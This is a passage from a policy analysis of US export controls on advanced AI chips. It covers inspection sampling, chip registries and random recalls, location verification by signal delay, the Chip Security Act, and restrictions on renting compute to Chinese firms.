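The rule would have mattered most in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, because those buyers ordered billions of dollars' worth of servers openly. BIS would have had to approve the sales in advance, though it might still have done so, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly had false leases to show anyone who asked.

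Hao Global's papers misdescribed the goods, and people who ship goods that way are unlikely to apply for a licence. In such cases, the main benefit of requiring one is that customs officers now have a reason to stop any advanced chips going to Malaysia without a licence.

Southeast Asia was a sensible place to start, since C4ADS found in September 2026 that smugglers were still moving chips to China through the region. But they could switch to other countries. Eight of the servers in the Keelung case allegedly went through Japan and Hong Kong, and Japan is not on the new list. More than 8,000 AI chips reportedly went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. BIS can add countries as it discovers new routes, but each addition delays lawful sales there. Smugglers could also exploit the exemption for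 American-headquartered buyers unless BIS reads the monthly reports closely, since several defendants ran American companies.

Diverters may also doubt that the rule will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The administration issued the rule as President Trump left to meet President Xi, and Trump often threatens technology restrictions before such meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). A smuggler could reasonably guess that Trump might trade the rule away, although his administration could equally keep it as leverage.

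### How many sites to inspect

Officials do not need to visit every data centre to learn whether diversion is common. If a share d of all sites has diverted its chips and inspectors visit n sites chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one diverted site = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 10 percent of sites have diverted their chips, inspecting 20 sites gives about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one of them, provided inspectors cannot be deceived. The next table gives other cases.

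| Share of sites that diverted chips | 10 inspections | 20 inspections | 50 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

If 10 percent of sites are diverted but inspectors recognise only half of the diverted sites they visit, the results are the same as if 5 percent were diverted and inspectors recognised them all. The chance of finding at least one in 20 visits falls from 88 to 64 percent, and officials would need about 41 visits to get back to 88 percent. Making inspectors better at recognising diversion can therefore help as much as doubling their number.

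Inspections can be likely to catch somebody and still leave each diverter fairly safe. Suppose there are 400 sites, of which 40 have diverted chips. Twenty random visits would catch two diverters on average, so each diverter has a 5 percent chance of being caught. That is below the break-even chance of 12 to 35 percent for people who take a one-tenth share of the profit. But if officials could use warning signs to narrow the search to 100 sites that include all 40, 20 visits would catch eight on average, and each diverter's risk would rise to 20 percent. Officials should still choose some sites at random, or diverters who avoid the known warning signs would face no risk.

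Visits must also come as a surprise. A buyer who knows the date can prepare, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with their dummy servers. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable safeguard. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill does not require random or short-notice visits. Rehman has no legal experience, but the objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could meet it by requiring short notice in the detailed rules.

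BIS had one officer covering Southeast Asia and Australasia in 2025, so even 20 surprise visits a year would have been ambitious. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS start accrediting private auditors to do some of the work. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro allegations is a reason for BIS to choose the auditor, or at least not to let the inspected company choose.

### Records of who has which chips

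An inspector can notice missing chips only if they know how many should be there. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer has now. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventories of their chips. BIS did require inventories and twice-yearly reports from data centres that it approved in advance under a programme for trusted buyers.

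With an inventory, an inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers, and the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, whether the site should hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. Inspectors can learn something even without an inventory, since a building with room for 50 servers can't contain 500.

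Avellar and Grunewald also propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. If a registered chip turned up in China, agents could start with its last recorded owner instead of working backwards through a chain of shell companies. BIS could also compare exporters' records with buyers' records and investigate where they differ. However, the registry would be incomplete unless foreign resellers reported their sales, and BIS can't easily force a small reseller in another country to do that.

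A registry would also let BIS recall chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, and a late or missing chip would prompt an investigation. This might cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. BIS could lend owners a substitute while it held theirs.

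Unlike site visits, random recalls threaten large diverters much more than small ones. Suppose the registry lists a million chips and BIS recalls 1,000 a year. A diverter who has sold 100 of the registered chips has about a 10 percent chance of having at least one recalled that year. The chance is 63 percent for a diverter who has sold 1,000 and almost 100 percent for one who has sold 10,000. Random recalls therefore remove the advantage that large operators have in the tax model of enforcement, where they can spread a fixed risk of prison over more chips.

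Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a genuine chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes mail-in and video inspections as less robust than the electronic location checks described below. Nobody seems to have tried random recalls on AI chips, so neither judgement is based on experience.

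Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency once concentrated on the facilities that governments declared, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Chip inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they only have to notice that chips have disappeared from the declared data centre in Malaysia, not find the hidden one in China. But they will miss chips that never appeared in anyone's records.

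### How location verification works

A chip's response time is evidence of its location because signals take time to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message, and the chip replies using a cryptographic key that identifies it. Signals move through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly isn't in Shenzhen. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because networks are often slow for reasons other than distance.

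Developers have already built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a dedicated network of servers would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 420 chips at $30,000 each.

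Following up the results would probably cost more. If operators replace 0.45 percent of their chips each year, about 4,500 in every million would stop replying for innocent reasons, or roughly 12 a day. A registry of replacements could explain most of them. Agents would still have to investigate the rest, which may be why CSET recommends combining location checks with physical inspections.

The method works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't follow chips through shipping and storage. It might not have kept the Super Micro servers out of China. But if BIS had required the buyer to connect them within, say, 60 days, the lack of a signal would have alerted officials by the summer of 2025, months before the first arrests. Arrests within two or three months of a delivery would give diverters less time to repeat the scheme, and news of the arrests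 would reach other diverters while they were planning similar schemes.

CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, so that BIS can compare the results before requiring any particular method. This would delay some of the benefit, but a system that BIS required before testing it might miss diversion and give officials false confidence.

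Nvidia already offers part of what a location-checking system needs. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Its use is optional, so it can help honest operators notice theft but is unlikely to expose dishonest ones. Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing location checks based on signal delays, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first.

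### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from passage to require that exported advanced chips carry a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose among facility inspections, statements from companies and electronic location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's effect depends on that choice. Signed statements would add little, because diverters already make false declarations, whereas location signals backed by inspections would produce evidence that doesn't depend on the buyer's word.

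The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July supporters moved to add the act and two other measures on China to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package. Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act.

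The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But Nvidia is building a similar system, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. The association can still fairly call them untested, because it is unclear whether they work well enough to justify a legal requirement.

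### Objections about trust and privacy

Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company or government. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia sees any kind of tracking as a threat to overseas customers' trust, and so to its market share.

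Supporters reply that a location check doesn't need access to a customer's data or the ability to switch off chips. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* says the industry strongly resisted earlier proposals for "kill switches", which made little progress. It argues that reliable location checks could make trade with American partners easier. BIS could, for instance, relax licensing for a Malaysian data centre whose chips regularly respond to location checks. This would be more attractive now than before November, because exporters to Malaysia now need a licence.

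Privacy is harder to guarantee. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that chip companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSET would rather have an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the system, because chip makers have a conflict of interest in policing their own customers. An independent operator would probably detect more diversion, but customers would have to trust another organisation with the locations of their data centres.

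Lawful buyers who object strongly might choose Chinese chips instead. Nobody seems to have measured how many would. The risk is probably small while American chips are far better and in short supply. It is probably greater for government data centres than for commercial ones.

Location checks also show only where a chip is, not who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. To control who uses the chips, the government has to regulate data centres' customers as well as the chips themselves.

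### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies have been able to rent chips abroad lawfully instead of smuggling them. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import.

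The November rule restricts this by requiring a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, or owned by companies headquartered there. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts linked data centres together if they work as one, and it also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

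Data centre operators should be easier to deter than smugglers because they own large buildings full of equipment, have records of who rented what, and need more chips every year or two. An operator that loses access to new American chips may lose its business. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. Such audits would test operators' compliance more directly than a location check.

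The government's legal authority is less certain. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that existing law does not clearly let BIS control rented computing. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would settle the matter (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate, and the new one faces resistance from industry and foreign governments (Carnegie Endowment 2026). The November rule may be on firmer legal ground because it controls the export of the chips rather than their rental. Even so, Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable", and an operator facing a penalty would probably contest them.

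Restricting rentals could also increase smuggling. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Johor may pay a diverter for them, and prices on China's black market were already rising before the rule. A smuggled chip is worse for the American government than a rented one, because the government can't observe the smuggling and nobody outside China can recover the chip once it is there. The government can observe rentals, and the operator can cut off a customer. The government therefore needs to combine the rule with effective action against smuggling.

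### Buying chips inside the United States

Chinese-owned companies can apparently still buy advanced chips in the United States without a licence. BIS's May 2026 guidance covers only destinations outside the country, according to Quartz (2026), and the November rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

This route weakens the controls even when no one smuggles a chip, because a Chinese company's engineers can train models in California that they could not train in Shenzhen. It can also supply smugglers. Hao Global and the property company in Tampa allegedly bought chips in the United States before exporting them, and a licensing rule for exports to Malaysia does not require a US seller to check a domestic buyer.

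When chips are in California, agents can at least get a search warrant for the data centre and arrest its managers, which they could not do in Shenzhen. Congress could also extend the registry or the location checks to domestic sales. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so a domestic buyer could still hold thousands of chips that BIS could not locate until someone tried to ship them abroad.
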